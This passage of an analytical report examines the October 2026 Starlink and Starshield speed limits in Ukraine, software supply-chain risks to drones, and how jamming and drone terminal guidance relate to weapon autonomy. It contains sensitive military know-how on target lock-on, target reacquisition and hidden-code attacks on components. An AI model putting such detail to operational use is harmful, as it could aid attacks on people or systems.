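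Russian units looked for ways around it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes attempts to recruit Ukrainian citizens to register contraband terminals, and bots on the messaging service Telegram that supposedly activated them remotely. Ruslan Leviev, an investigator who follows the Russian army, thought soldiers might be able to change a terminal's serial number. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine exploited these efforts by charging some Russian users phony fees.

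Most of the evidence for the effect comes from Ukrainian officers and analysts writing within weeks of the block. The Institute for the Study of War expected Russia to struggle "in the near term", and the commander near Lyman thought the Russians only needed time to expand their own alternatives. Relay drones can already replace some of the lost range.

Still, Ukraine could not have achieved this by jamming, which would also have disrupted its own terminals. A register let SpaceX cut off one side while still serving the other in the same area. The case supports access control, but not control by one company. Ukraine or a group of European states could keep the same kind of register for a network of their own. Some of these tools might also help enforce an arms agreement.

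### The restrictions of October 2026

Eight months later, a speed limit hampered the army it was meant to help. Ukraine had gained access to Starshield by December 2024. Germany was paying for the contract, which ran until April 2027, according to a journalist's sources cited by Militarnyi. Neither country controlled the service.

On the night of 14 October, Ukrainian crews began losing contact with moving drones, without any warning from SpaceX. Links failed at drone speeds of between 72 and 161 km/h, depending on the unit and type of drone, and at least three units reported regularly losing contact at 75 km/h. Lyukov said the problem affected the whole combat zone, the occupied territories and Ukraine's rear.

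The speeds of 72 km/h and 161 km/h equal 45 and 100 miles an hour, so both ends of the range look like limits that somebody had set. An overloaded network would be unlikely to fail at such round numbers. The lower figure is also close to the limit that already applied to ordinary terminals, and crews would have seen roughly this if their accounts had lost the exemption. But a software error could also have removed the exemption, and Lyukov did not rule that out.

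By 15 October the terminals were working again at speeds of up to 160 km/h. That was fast enough for many reconnaissance and supply drones but too slow for interceptors. A propeller-driven Shahed flies at roughly 180 km/h, so an interceptor limited to 160 km/h cannot catch one from behind, and Russia's jet-powered version is even faster.

The cap stayed in place for more than a week. On 23 October Zelenskyy said speed limits were still affecting Starlink and Starshield. Connections began to recover that night, and on 24 October the Defence Ministry reported stable links on objects moving faster than 400 km/h, according to CP24's *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026).

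Air defence suffered most visibly. Averre describes some of Ukraine's most effective interceptor drones as "practically useless" during the restrictions. Ravid (2026) reports in *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* that the limits also hampered drones carrying supplies to soldiers at the front. They hampered attacks on Russian troops and supply lines in occupied territory as well. Commanders spoke of lost drones and disrupted missions, but none of these accounts gives the number of drones lost or Shaheds that got through.

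Ravid says that strikes deep inside Russia are also harder when Starlink is not working fully. But Lyukov points out that Ukrainian forces have never had Starlink over Russian territory, so the limits could not have stopped a drone on its way to a refinery there and at most affected the part of its flight over Ukraine.

### Conflicting accounts of who was responsible

President Trump had been pressing Ukraine to stop attacking refineries, and he blamed the attacks for high energy prices before the American midterm elections. At a meeting in Miami on 9 October, five days before the links failed, his envoys told Ukrainian officials that Washington was frustrated with the strikes. Zelenskyy saw the restrictions as retaliation.

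Reuters reported on 15 October that the order had come from inside the White House. The article, carried by The Straits Times as *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), relies on two American officials and one Western official, all anonymous. They said Defense Department leaders had received a message that Starshield needed to be slowed for the Ukrainian military. They did not say who had made the decision or carried it out. A senior Ukrainian official separately said Kyiv had been told it was a White House decision.

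A senior American official answered, "No such request was ever made by the president." The White House did not say whether anyone else there had made one and separately called the disruption a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026).

Trump said he had not made the decision and that Musk should not be blamed. Vice President JD Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth denied that the administration was involved, and Rubio said it had "nothing to do" with Starlink's decisions.

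Musk partly changed his account. In mid-October he wrote that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, so any limit on it was up to the military or the president. On 24 October, after the service had recovered, he said that SpaceX had restricted the commercial Starlink service because Ukraine was using it for offensive drone strikes. Zoria (2026), in *Full speed returned to Ukraine’s satellite links on Saturday morning*, quotes him as saying "We simply enforced our terms". He still held the government responsible for Starshield, according to KSL's *Musk says he was behind Starlink speed restriction*.

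Musk said that Starlink was limited to "civilian or defensive use", but under the terms that Silverman (2026) quotes in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*, the service is not designed or intended for "offensive or defensive weaponry". That wording applies equally to an interceptor that shoots down a Shahed and a drone that bombs a fuel depot. SpaceX had known for years that Ukraine put Starlink terminals on drones, and had already acted against the practice by February 2023.

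Musk's two statements can both be true if SpaceX limited Starlink under its own rules while the government limited Starshield. That would not explain the Starshield failures, which Ukrainian officials complained about first. A malfunction could explain how the failures began, but it would not easily explain a steady cap of 100 miles an hour or Musk's statement that his company had closed a "loophole".

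The account from Reuters' sources is the most likely of the three because it explains more than the others and the official denial covers only the president, but the sources are anonymous. Nine senators from both parties have asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether the department or its contractors contributed. An inspector general can demand the messages and account records that would show who changed the limit.

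### Rival networks

The October restrictions led Ukraine and other European countries to look for another supplier. Axe (2026), in *Europe*, interpreted the restrictions as an urgent message to Europeans. On 1 December, militaries were still "scrambling for alternatives", according to Tucker and Lawrence (2026), in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*.

Novelly and Demarest (2026), in *Ukraine's Starlink woes spur Europe to look for non-Musk alternatives*, count more than 11,000 satellites for SpaceX and some 600 for Eutelsat, the French-based company that runs OneWeb. The other figures in the table come mainly from Averre, but the cost of IRIS² comes from Worldcrunch and the plans for OBRIA come from Vivdych (2026), in *At least 100 satellites, fast but maybe not as fast as Starlink*.

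| Network | Satellites | Cost | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneWeb (Eutelsat) | About 600 in orbit | Up to $10,000 for a terminal, plus expensive service | Now, but with heavy terminals |
| IRIS² (European Union) | 348 planned | More than €10 billion | First launches not expected before 2029 |
| OBRIA (HIMERA of Ukraine and GomSpace of Denmark) | One test satellite; at least 100 needed | Later stages could cost far more than the test | One to two years in good conditions |
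| ICEYE and Nokia (Finland) | Still exploring a network for Ukraine | Not settled | First satellites of their wider programme in 2028 |

OneWeb is the only one of these that a Ukrainian unit could use today. Its satellites fly at about 1,200 kilometres, so a signal's round trip between crew and drone takes at least 16 milliseconds, which is short enough for steering by video. The terminal is a larger obstacle than the delay. Eutelsat's portable military model weighs around nine kilograms, which could use up a small attack drone's whole payload. A Starlink Mini weighs about one kilogram. Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *Can Europe step in as Ukraine struggles with Starlink* (2026) also considered OneWeb unsuited to the front line and said Ukraine would have to replace its terminals. OneWeb could still serve headquarters and vehicles, which would leave more Starlink terminals for drones.

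A network for Ukraine alone has to be surprisingly large, because low-orbit satellites cannot stay over one country. The share of the Earth's surface that a single satellite can serve is

*s* = ½(1 − cos *θ*), with *θ* = arccos[*R* cos *ε* / (*R* + *h*)] − *ε*

where

- *R* is the radius of the Earth, 6,371 kilometres;
- *h* is the satellite's height;
- *ε* is the lowest angle above the horizon at which a terminal can use it;
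- *θ* is the angle, measured at the Earth's centre, between the point below the satellite and the edge of the area it serves.

At a height of 550 kilometres, with *ε* at 25 degrees, *θ* is about 8.5 degrees and *s* about 0.54%. If a hundred satellites were spread evenly, an average of about half a satellite would be within reach of any given place. Orbits that turn back just north of Ukraine would raise the average there to about one. The Ukrainian firm's estimate of at least 100 therefore looks like a minimum, with little to spare for failed satellites or heavy traffic.

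Its timetable also looks optimistic. Vivdych reports that the wait for a SpaceX launch is at least 22 months unless the customer makes special arrangements, which would use up nearly all of the two years planned for getting most of the satellites into orbit. Ground terminals are also scarce. IRIS² has far more funding, but Worldcrunch's older date of 2030 for the full network is hard to reconcile with first launches in 2029.

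Canada's Telesat may offer another backup. *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) describes a CA$2.3 billion contract for the company's Lightspeed network. The Pentagon says it is also looking for competitors to Starlink. Russia has put more than 30 satellites of its own network, Rassvet, into orbit, well below the minimum for continuous service by the estimate above.

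Several alternatives to SpaceX's satellite network still depend on the company for launches. A SpaceX rocket launched the test satellite for OBRIA on 1 October, and Eutelsat is preparing to launch 32 replacement satellites for OneWeb on another. This dependence is milder than relying on SpaceX for the network itself, because a launch company can delay a network but cannot switch it off once it is in orbit. The network's owner still can, so a Ukrainian unit that moved to OneWeb would depend on Eutelsat instead of SpaceX. An army with terminals for both networks would lose its satellite links only if both operators failed or refused to provide service at the same time.

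## Networked software, updates and suppliers

An army that pays for two satellite networks may still load the same software onto every drone. Many parties handle that software before it reaches the weapon, and each adds to the attack surface, the set of points where an intruder could enter or influence a system. An intruder at one of these points doesn't need a jammer near the front and may act months before the battle.

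The long-range attack drone from the first section runs several programs. One flies the aircraft, another recognizes targets, and the navigation receiver and satellite terminal each have firmware, which is software built into a piece of hardware. The drone's maker probably wrote only part of this software. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reports that many American weapons rely on commercial and open-source software and inherit any flaws in it.

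### From the developer to the drone

The table follows the software from its origins to the drone, and the drone's data back to the developer.

| Step | What an intruder could change | Check that should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside code and components | A code library, chip or sensor that the maker buys or downloads | A list of all components and their origins; review and testing before use |
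| Building and signing | The finished program, even if the source code is clean | A second, separate build from the same source, which should give an identical program |
| Update server | The file that the fleet downloads | The drone verifies the maker's signature and refuses older versions |
| Ground station | Maps, search areas, target profiles, or the crew's display | A second person's approval, and a comparison with what the drone has actually loaded |
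| Drone | Installed software, for instance during repair or storage | A signature check every time the drone starts |
| Returned data | Images or labels for training the next recognition model | Records of each image's origin, and a test on images kept apart from the training data |

Several of these checks depend on digital signatures. The maker's computer condenses the program into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits long, which changes unpredictably if anyone alters even a single bit. It then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The drone calculates the fingerprint of the file it received and uses the maker's public key to check that the signature matches. Since the drone holds only the public key, an enemy who captures the drone cannot use that key to sign new software.

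Many small drones lack this protection. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) lists unsigned updates as an open problem because an attacker could use them to run malicious code on the drone, sometimes remotely. The survey adds that tampering with hardware during manufacture or distribution is hard to detect without strict control of suppliers. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* points out that tight limits on size, weight and power keep small drones from using conventional security measures.

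A signature shows who approved a program and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the program is safe. If an intruder alters the code before the maker signs it, every drone will accept the altered program. Shrestha and colleagues describe attacks of this type, in which someone compromises a software vendor before the product reaches the customer. Building the program again on another machine would expose tampering with the first machine, but it would not expose a compromised library that both builds include.

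A signature check does not stop a drone from installing an outdated version with a known flaw, because that version's signature is still valid. The drone also needs a version counter that only goes up. Without one, an intruder on the update server could send the fleet back to the flawed version. The KA-SAT attackers reached a server that delivered updates to modems, and their attack showed how many devices one such server can affect.

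Mission data is harder to protect than programs because it changes every day. The manufacturer cannot sign each new search area in advance, so the crew's ground station has to approve it. An intruder who controls that station can add a valid approval to a false map, just as they could to false orders sent over a command link. Reading the loaded mission back on a separate device and comparing it with the written order would catch this, but it takes time before every launch.

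The data that drones collect needs separate protection. Developers use images from earlier flights to retrain the recognition model, after people or software have labelled what each image shows. An enemy may be able to influence this process without breaking into any network, by repainting vehicles or putting out decoys for the drones to film. If the labels are wrong, the next model may overlook a type of military vehicle or mistake a civilian one for it. The maker will then sign the model without knowing about the fault. Testing the model on a fixed set of trusted images can catch some errors, but only those that the images happen to reveal. No one can find the fault simply by reading the model, because it consists of millions of numbers, which would also make it hard to inspect under a treaty.

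### When every drone has the same flaw

Suppose an army launches 100 drones, and each has a 1% chance of failing for reasons of its own, such as a loose connector. The probability that exactly *k* of them fail is

*P*(*k*) = [100! / (*k*! (100 − *k*)!)] × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

Adding this up for *k* = 10 and above gives about 0.000000076, so ten or more drones fail together about once in 13 million launches of this size.

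Now suppose the drones have no individual faults but share one piece of software, with a 1% chance of containing a flaw that disables them all. The expected loss is still one drone (0.01 × 100), but the chance of losing the whole fleet is 1%. Losing all the drones to a shared flaw is called a common-mode failure. Average reliability figures do not show this risk, because both fleets lose one drone per launch on average.

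Sabotage is worse than this calculation suggests, because an intruder who controls a flaw can wait to trigger it until the drones are most needed. A random flaw is as likely to appear in an exercise as in a war.

The army could split the fleet between two independently written programs, each with a 1% chance of a disabling flaw. The chance of losing all 100 drones then falls to 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, but the chance of losing at least half of them nearly doubles, to 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. If both programs use the same outside library, and half of each program's 1% risk comes from that library, the chance of losing everything rises to about 0.5%. The army would also have to test and repair two programs instead of one.

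An easier precaution is to update ten drones first and wait a few days before updating the rest. This limits the damage from mistakes and from sabotage that takes effect at once, but not from code that stays inactive until the rest have been updated.

### Hidden code in a simulated satellite

For *Silent Subversion*, Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar (2026) built a component with such code and ran it in NOS3, a NASA simulator for small satellites. The component targeted the star tracker, a camera that uses the positions of the stars to work out which way the satellite is pointing. They disguised it as a supplier's harmless add-on. It raised no warnings during integration and testing, because the malicious part stayed inactive until the software had been running for a set time.

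Once active, the component waited for the ground controllers to switch on the star tracker, then switched it off and sent false readings in its place once a second. The ground software displayed these readings as genuine and showed the tracker as working. Its logs did not record which program on the satellite had produced a message, so they would not have helped investigators.

The attack worked because programs on the satellite exchange messages over a shared internal channel that identifies the sender only by a label, and any program can use any label. Defences against false radio signals do not stop this attack, because the false data originates on board.

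Vanlyssel and colleagues propose watching for unusual commands, having each program authenticate its messages, and comparing the star tracker's readings with other sensors or with a physical model of the satellite's motion. These measures all use processing power and energy, which are limited on small satellites. They also recommend that a satellite not react drastically to readings from a single sensor.

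The experiment showed that hidden code could deceive ground controllers, but not that it could send a satellite off course. The team did not measure how large a false reading would need to be to cause a particular movement. They tested one sensor, only in simulation, and assumed that the attacker had access to a supplier and knew the satellite's message formats in detail. Vanlyssel and colleagues know of no publicly confirmed case of such an attack in orbit.

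A drone whose components trust each other in the same way would have the same weakness. It is harder to judge how likely a supplier is to let in a malicious component. Vollmer, who interviewed 19 officials, company representatives and academics for a 2021 thesis, found that NATO's supply chain for satellites was mostly unregulated. She blamed its security gaps on factors including old systems, off-the-shelf technology and a shortage of staff. Her findings are evidence that attackers have an opportunity to plant a component, but not that any have done so.

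### What American testers found

The 2018 GAO review is the best-known official evidence on the security of weapons. GAO staff read reports on cybersecurity tests the Pentagon carried out between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed test organizations, the NSA and the offices in charge of nine major weapons programmes. Nearly every major weapon that went through operational testing in those years had flaws that an adversary could use to stop it doing its job.

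The testers mostly used simple methods. One team of two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Several weapons ran commercial software that still had its default passwords, and the testers looked these up on the internet. One team made a message appear on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

Operators often failed to notice the intruders, and one team worked undetected for several weeks. In another test the alarm system detected the attack, but its warning light was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it. Repairs were also slow, and one weapon's managers had corrected only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier test.

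Some programme officials objected that testers received more information about their systems than a real enemy would have. Test organizations and the NSA answered that a real enemy has months or years, while one test team had only 41 hours. The testers' case is stronger, because the tests also left out attacks through counterfeit parts, and in one case the testers were not allowed to attack the contractor's network, on which the weapon relied.

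However, the results come from weapons still in development, whose makers had time to fix the flaws before delivery. For security reasons, GAO did not name the weapons, so outsiders cannot tell how many of them could select targets on their own.

The newest figures are in the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the office judged whether 12 systems could survive enemy action, including cyberattack. It rated six as survivable, two as partly survivable and four as not survivable, and attributed the shortfalls mainly to cyber weaknesses. Over the previous nine years, it rated 40 of 132 systems (30%) as survivable.

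The rise from 30% to 50% is weak evidence of progress. If the underlying rate were still 30%, a group of 12 systems would include six or more survivable ones about one time in eight. The systems tested also differ from year to year. As in 2018, testers were not allowed to examine some networks and subsystems. DOT&E recommends examining the places where the military's software is written and its suppliers.

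One of its entries shows how a tight schedule can limit security testing. LTAMDS is a new Army radar that guides Patriot air defences. The Army tested prototypes against cyberattack in 2024, and the results are classified. When the report appeared in March 2026, the Army planned to send two specially configured radars to Guam early in fiscal 2027, but the tests meant to support that decision would not cover cybersecurity.

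GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that a reorganization ordered by the Secretary of Defense cut the test office's authorized civilian posts from 89 in May 2025 to 30 a month later. By January 2026 the number had risen to 45. Authorized posts for cyber assessment fell from ten to five and then rose to nine. But the number of programmes under the office's oversight dropped from 265 to 173 in a year, for several reasons. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's conclusion that the staff cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". A future fall in reported flaws could therefore partly reflect fewer inspections.

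### The Army's command network

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's new network for connecting soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Crews can use its applications to plan missions and operate drones, so although NGC2 isn't a weapon, it belongs at the ground-station step in the table. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, won a $100 million contract for the prototype, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms as partners.

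On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official, signed an internal memo that rated the prototype of Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication system "very high risk". Reuters obtained the memo, and its report appears in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025). Any authorized user could open every application and all data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no record of what they did. It also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not checked. One of these contained 25 serious code flaws, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that had yet to be assessed. Chiulli concluded that "we cannot verify that the software itself is secure".

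Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot" and said the problems had already been dealt with as part of normal development. Palantir said the review had found no vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, described the memo as part of a process for finding and reducing such risks, and Collins (2025) reports that the Army said it had resolved them.

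Security reviews are meant to find flaws in prototypes, and some of the 600 or more unassessed flaws may have been harmless. But Palantir's answer does not address the memo's main complaints, which concerned access, record-keeping and other companies' applications. An intruder could enter through the weakest of those applications even if Palantir's own code had no flaws.

The Army went ahead with both companies. In June 2026 it chose Anduril, with Palantir, to supply the common data layer, its first major contract for the network after the prototype phase, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that by August the network combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Army officials said every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before use, and that scanning continues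 afterwards. If they are right, these checks resolve the complaint about unchecked applications. They also said security had shaped the platform from the beginning, which is hard to reconcile with the memo.

During a recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators looked for the cause. Axios does not report whether anyone had tampered with the application. Automatic isolation can stop an intrusion from spreading, but in combat a false alarm could cut soldiers off from a tool they are using, and an enemy might try to trigger one. Some soldiers at the exercise kept whiteboard maps as a backup, partly because they were still learning to use the tablets.

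### What AI changes for attackers and defenders

AI models can now search code for flaws much faster than human reviewers. Unreleased models found the cryptographic weaknesses described earlier, and the models' developers reported those weaknesses to the American government. An enemy with a comparable model would keep any flaws it found secret.

Defenders start with an advantage because a weapon's maker can search the source code for flaws before release, while an enemy usually has to work from a captured weapon or from the open-source parts it contains. The Pentagon has tried to use this advantage through a project called CADAVER, which uses machine learning to find flaws in complex military software. DOT&E reports that development finished in fiscal 2025 but doesn't say how many flaws were found.

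AI tools that help both sides find software flaws can benefit the defender overall, as a simple model shows. Suppose a program contains 200 flaws and its maker finds and repairs 90% of them, leaving 20. If the enemy has a 50% chance of finding each remaining flaw, it will find about ten. If AI raises the maker's rate to 99% and the enemy's to 90%, only two flaws remain, and the enemy will find about two.

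This result depends on the maker repairing the flaws. If it finds 99% of them but repairs only half of those it finds, 101 remain and the enemy discovers about 91. The weapon that had only one of 20 flaws repaired and the Army applications with hundreds of unassessed flaws suggest that this case is realistic. A faster search finds more flaws, but people still have to decide which ones matter, change the code and test the weapon again.

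A security update can also help an enemy, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw that was fixed. If this takes 30 days and the army needs 90 days to update all its weapons, the last ones updated are exposed for 60 days. If AI cuts the attacker's work to one day and the army still needs 90, they are exposed for 89 days.

Armies therefore have a reason to update faster. The U.S. Army's *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum* reports that a speaker at the June 2026 Army software forum called for security work to become "much quicker" with the help of automation and AI. But faster updating leaves less time to find mistakes in the updates, and a faulty update that reaches every drone on the same day is another common-mode failure.

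### Why disconnection is only a partial answer

Keeping a weapon off networks prevents some attacks. For example, a missile with no connection to an update server cannot receive a destructive update from it. Several programme officials told GAO that their weapons were safer than other systems and typically had no direct connection to the internet.

Attackers can also get into a weapon's software through its radio and radar receivers. In an earlier report, DOT&E said that relatively simple cyberattacks by radio had caused critical mission disruptions in fiscal 2023. Maintenance computers and memory sticks can also carry malicious code. Vanlyssel and colleagues cite Stuxnet, malware that an insider had to bring into the isolated network of Iran's Natanz nuclear site. It damaged hundreds of centrifuges there while operators saw normal sensor readings.

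Even a weapon that needs neither a command link nor satellite navigation has software to maintain. The Army developed two updates for the new launch unit of its Javelin anti-tank missile after finding a software fault. According to DOT&E, the Army had not yet tested the updates with soldiers.

A disconnected weapon also keeps its old flaws for longer. Some deployed weapons receive updates only when they return to particular places, and commanders may have good reasons to postpone the updates. If researchers find three flaws a year in one of a missile's components, a missile stored for ten years without an update will contain about 30 flaws that an enemy could know about.

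An enemy could use only some of the 30 flaws. It can remotely exploit a flaw in the code that processes incoming radio messages, but it must reach the maintenance equipment to exploit one in the maintenance software. An army that knows exactly which components its weapons contain can first repair the flaws an enemy can reach and leave the others for the next overhaul. Installing signed updates at a depot, from equipment that never connects to other networks, avoids most of the risk of an online server but is slower. An update that changes how a weapon recognizes its targets may also need a new legal review before the weapon can return to service.

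## Does jamming push militaries towards autonomy?

The claim that jamming leads to autonomous weapons rests on four steps:

1. A human who controls a weapon from a distance needs a command link.
2. An enemy can cut the link.
3. A weapon that gives up when it loses the link has little military value.
4. Militaries will therefore let weapons finish their attacks alone.

Evidence from the war in Ukraine largely supports the first three. The last is ambiguous, because "finish alone" can mean that software completes an attack on a target a human has marked, or that it finds and selects the target itself. Only the second makes a drone an autonomous weapon, and there is much less evidence that jamming leads to it.

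### What a lost link costs

A human needs the command link to choose a target or cancel the attack during the flight, but a weapon can attack a target chosen before take-off without it. Pilots of first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that they steer through video goggles, usually choose the target in flight.

Links in Ukraine fail for several reasons. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed Ukrainian officers and drone makers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). She describes small Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers often cut its drones' links too, as do hills and buildings. The satellite operator can also make links fail. Kryzhanivska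 (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that speed limits on Starshield returned in November, and that after three days every mission using the service had reportedly failed.

This badly affects FPV crews. Operators told Bondar that missions with small, cheap FPVs typically succeed only 10 to 15% of the time. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) recounts that Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team until early 2025, came away "a bit disillusioned". Jajcay called standard FPVs "highly susceptible" to jamming.

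But jamming causes only some of the failures. Bondar also lists pilot error, delayed video, the radio horizon and moving targets. Software that steers the drone over the last few hundred metres helps with all of these, so militaries would want it even without jamming.

A lost link does not always end the mission. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, has a cruise control mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction through a jammed area. If the link returns on the other side, the pilot takes over again.

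### How terminal guidance finishes an attack

Bondar describes how a pilot uses VGI-9:

1. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission to unlock the targeting function, then flies the drone to the area by video.
2. The pilot looks for a target, with the help of an enlarged view in the corner of the screen.
3. After confirming the target by eye, the pilot switches on the lock.
4. The software steers the drone into the marked point. If the link still works, the pilot can shift the aim slightly. If the link has failed, the attack continues.

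TFL-1, a drone module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, draws a red square around the target when the pilot flips a switch. One algorithm follows the target from frame to frame, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

The camera limits how early the pilot can lock on. If it has 640 pixels across a 60-degree view, each pixel covers about 1.6 metres at a distance of one kilometre, so a six-metre truck spans less than four pixels. At 400 metres it spans about nine, which gives the software more to follow. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that TFL-1 steers the final 400 to 500 metres. Bondar gives an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat and up to two kilometres in the best conditions.

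All these distances are greater than the range of the small jammers, so the pilot can mark the target before the drone enters the jammed zone. At 100 km/h the drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, so it hits less than half a minute after the pilot's decision.

Russia uses a simpler version on a large scale. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) reports that every mass-produced model of the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, can finish its attack after losing the signal. Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025.

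Outsiders often cannot tell whether software or a pilot steered a weapon in the last seconds of an attack. An operator of the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, said an AI feature called "Ira" takes over on the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a reported Lancet strike on a fast naval drone told CSIS that the flight path looked like that of a human pilot.

### Reacquiring a lost target

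The software is less likely to attack the target a human chose if it loses sight of that target. Suppose a pilot marks a truck travelling at 50 km/h, the link fails, and the truck disappears behind trees. After five seconds it could be anywhere within about 70 metres of where it vanished. If the area contains five similar trucks per square kilometre, the chance that another one is inside that circle is less than one in ten, so the software can search there and will probably find the right truck.

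After 30 seconds the circle has a radius of more than 400 metres and contains, on average, between two and three other trucks. Software that attacks the first truck it detects could therefore attack one the pilot has not seen.

Designers can therefore keep reacquisition close to the pilot's decision by limiting the search time and area and requiring a close match with the stored image. They can also loosen these limits until the software accepts any truck on the road. Both settings use the same hardware, and there is no natural boundary between them.

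Losing a target is a particular problem for a system that does not recognize what it is following. According to CSIS, the Molniya's software follows a moving object that stands out from the background, without classifying it as a tank or a car. If it loses the target, it has little basis for rejecting a different vehicle that moves similarly and stands out as much.

Recognition software can make finer distinctions between objects, but it also makes it easier to remove the human operator. ZIR, another Ukrainian guidance kit, recognizes infantry, tanks and artillery as well as civilian cars and minivans. Its maker is working towards a version that flies to a zone, then finds and attacks targets there by itself.

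### How much terminal guidance raises hit rates

Bondar's study is the main source for the claim that autonomous guidance greatly improves results. It reports that the strike success rate rose from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The table compares this with other published figures.

| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| 10–15% for most small FPV missions; 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | Front-line operators interviewed by CSIS |
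| 10–20% without autonomous guidance, 70–80% with it | Agreement among CSIS's interviewees in the Ukrainian military and companies |
| 10 hits in 10 launches with TFL-1 | Early trials |
| About 50% with TFL-1 | One brigade's first 20 combat uses |
| Two to four times as effective with TFL-1 | The maker's claim |

The 70–80% success rate is a shared estimate rather than a test result, and some of the people who gave it sell drones. The study says this makes strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, but its figures imply a range of 3.5 to eight times. For a highly skilled pilot, the range would be 1.4 to 2.7 times. A strike also counts as a success if it hits within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which may not be close enough to destroy a tank.

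A drone's success rate also depends on whether it is measured per launch or per lock. If half of all drones get close enough to lock on and 75% of those hit, the success rate is 75% per lock but 37.5% per launch.

The TFL-1 results come from UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. After the perfect trials, the 412th Nemesis brigade reported a success rate of about 50%. If the true rate were 75%, the chance of ten or fewer hits in 20 attempts would be about 1 in 70. Ten hits would be even less likely if the true rate were still 20%. The module therefore probably helps ordinary pilots, though by less than Bondar's interviewees thought. If the brigade's pilots were already highly skilled, 50% might be no improvement.

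The newer sources provide more evidence of adoption than of accuracy. Smith (2026), in *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone*, reports that a drone with TFL-1 had become eligible for large-scale procurement by April 2026, and repeats the companies' claim of a two- to fourfold improvement. DroneXL (2026) calculates that such a gain, for 10 to 20% more money, would cut the cost per successful strike by roughly 40 to 70%, but warns that these are manufacturer's claims rather than independent test data.

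Doubling the hits for 20% more money is enough to justify the purchase, even if the hit rate stays below 70%. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it contracted that year. According to Axe, AI targeting spread widely among FPV drones in 2025 and in 2026 reached winged "middle-strike" drones, which attack supply routes up to about 240 kilometres behind the front.

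Ukraine also rewards units for using the guidance system. Units earn points for confirmed kills and spend them on equipment. Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* reports that a kill made with the system earns an extra point, worth about 10,000 hryvnias. This encourages units to use the system, but also to credit it with kills, so figures based on these claims may overstate its effectiveness.

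### Cable and better receivers

Militaries can also respond to jamming by protecting the command link. Ukraine's procurement agency supplied 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025, and by April 2026 the military had received more than 92% as many again, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). Jamming led some units to choose these cable-guided drones, which keep the pilot in control until impact, and the National Guard's units now fly mostly this type. This is evidence against the idea that jamming inevitably leads to autonomy.

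Fibre-optic cable is limited by its range and price. Most units use it at 15 to 25 kilometres, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), though some teams go further. Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones* reports that the price of fibre rose in early 2026 from about $4–5 per kilometre to $20 and sometimes $30. The price of a 20-kilometre reel rose from at most $100 to between $400 and $600, while a TFL-1 module costs less than $100.

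In EMPR's *Ukraine Unveils AI FPV Drone That Hits Without Signal*, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who heads The Fourth Law, presents autonomous FPVs as a real alternative to fibre. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the price difference supports his claim. A shortage of fibre can therefore push an army towards onboard guidance even when fibre works well against jamming.

At longer ranges, satellite links are the main way to keep a human in control, and satellite operators can restrict them. *Major Ukrainian Arms Maker Rethinking Future Reliance On Starlink* (Altman, 2026) reports that a major Ukrainian arms maker was reconsidering its reliance on Starlink after the October speed limits, though the alternatives had "massive drawbacks". An unreliable supplier gives weapon makers the same reason to do without the link as jamming does.

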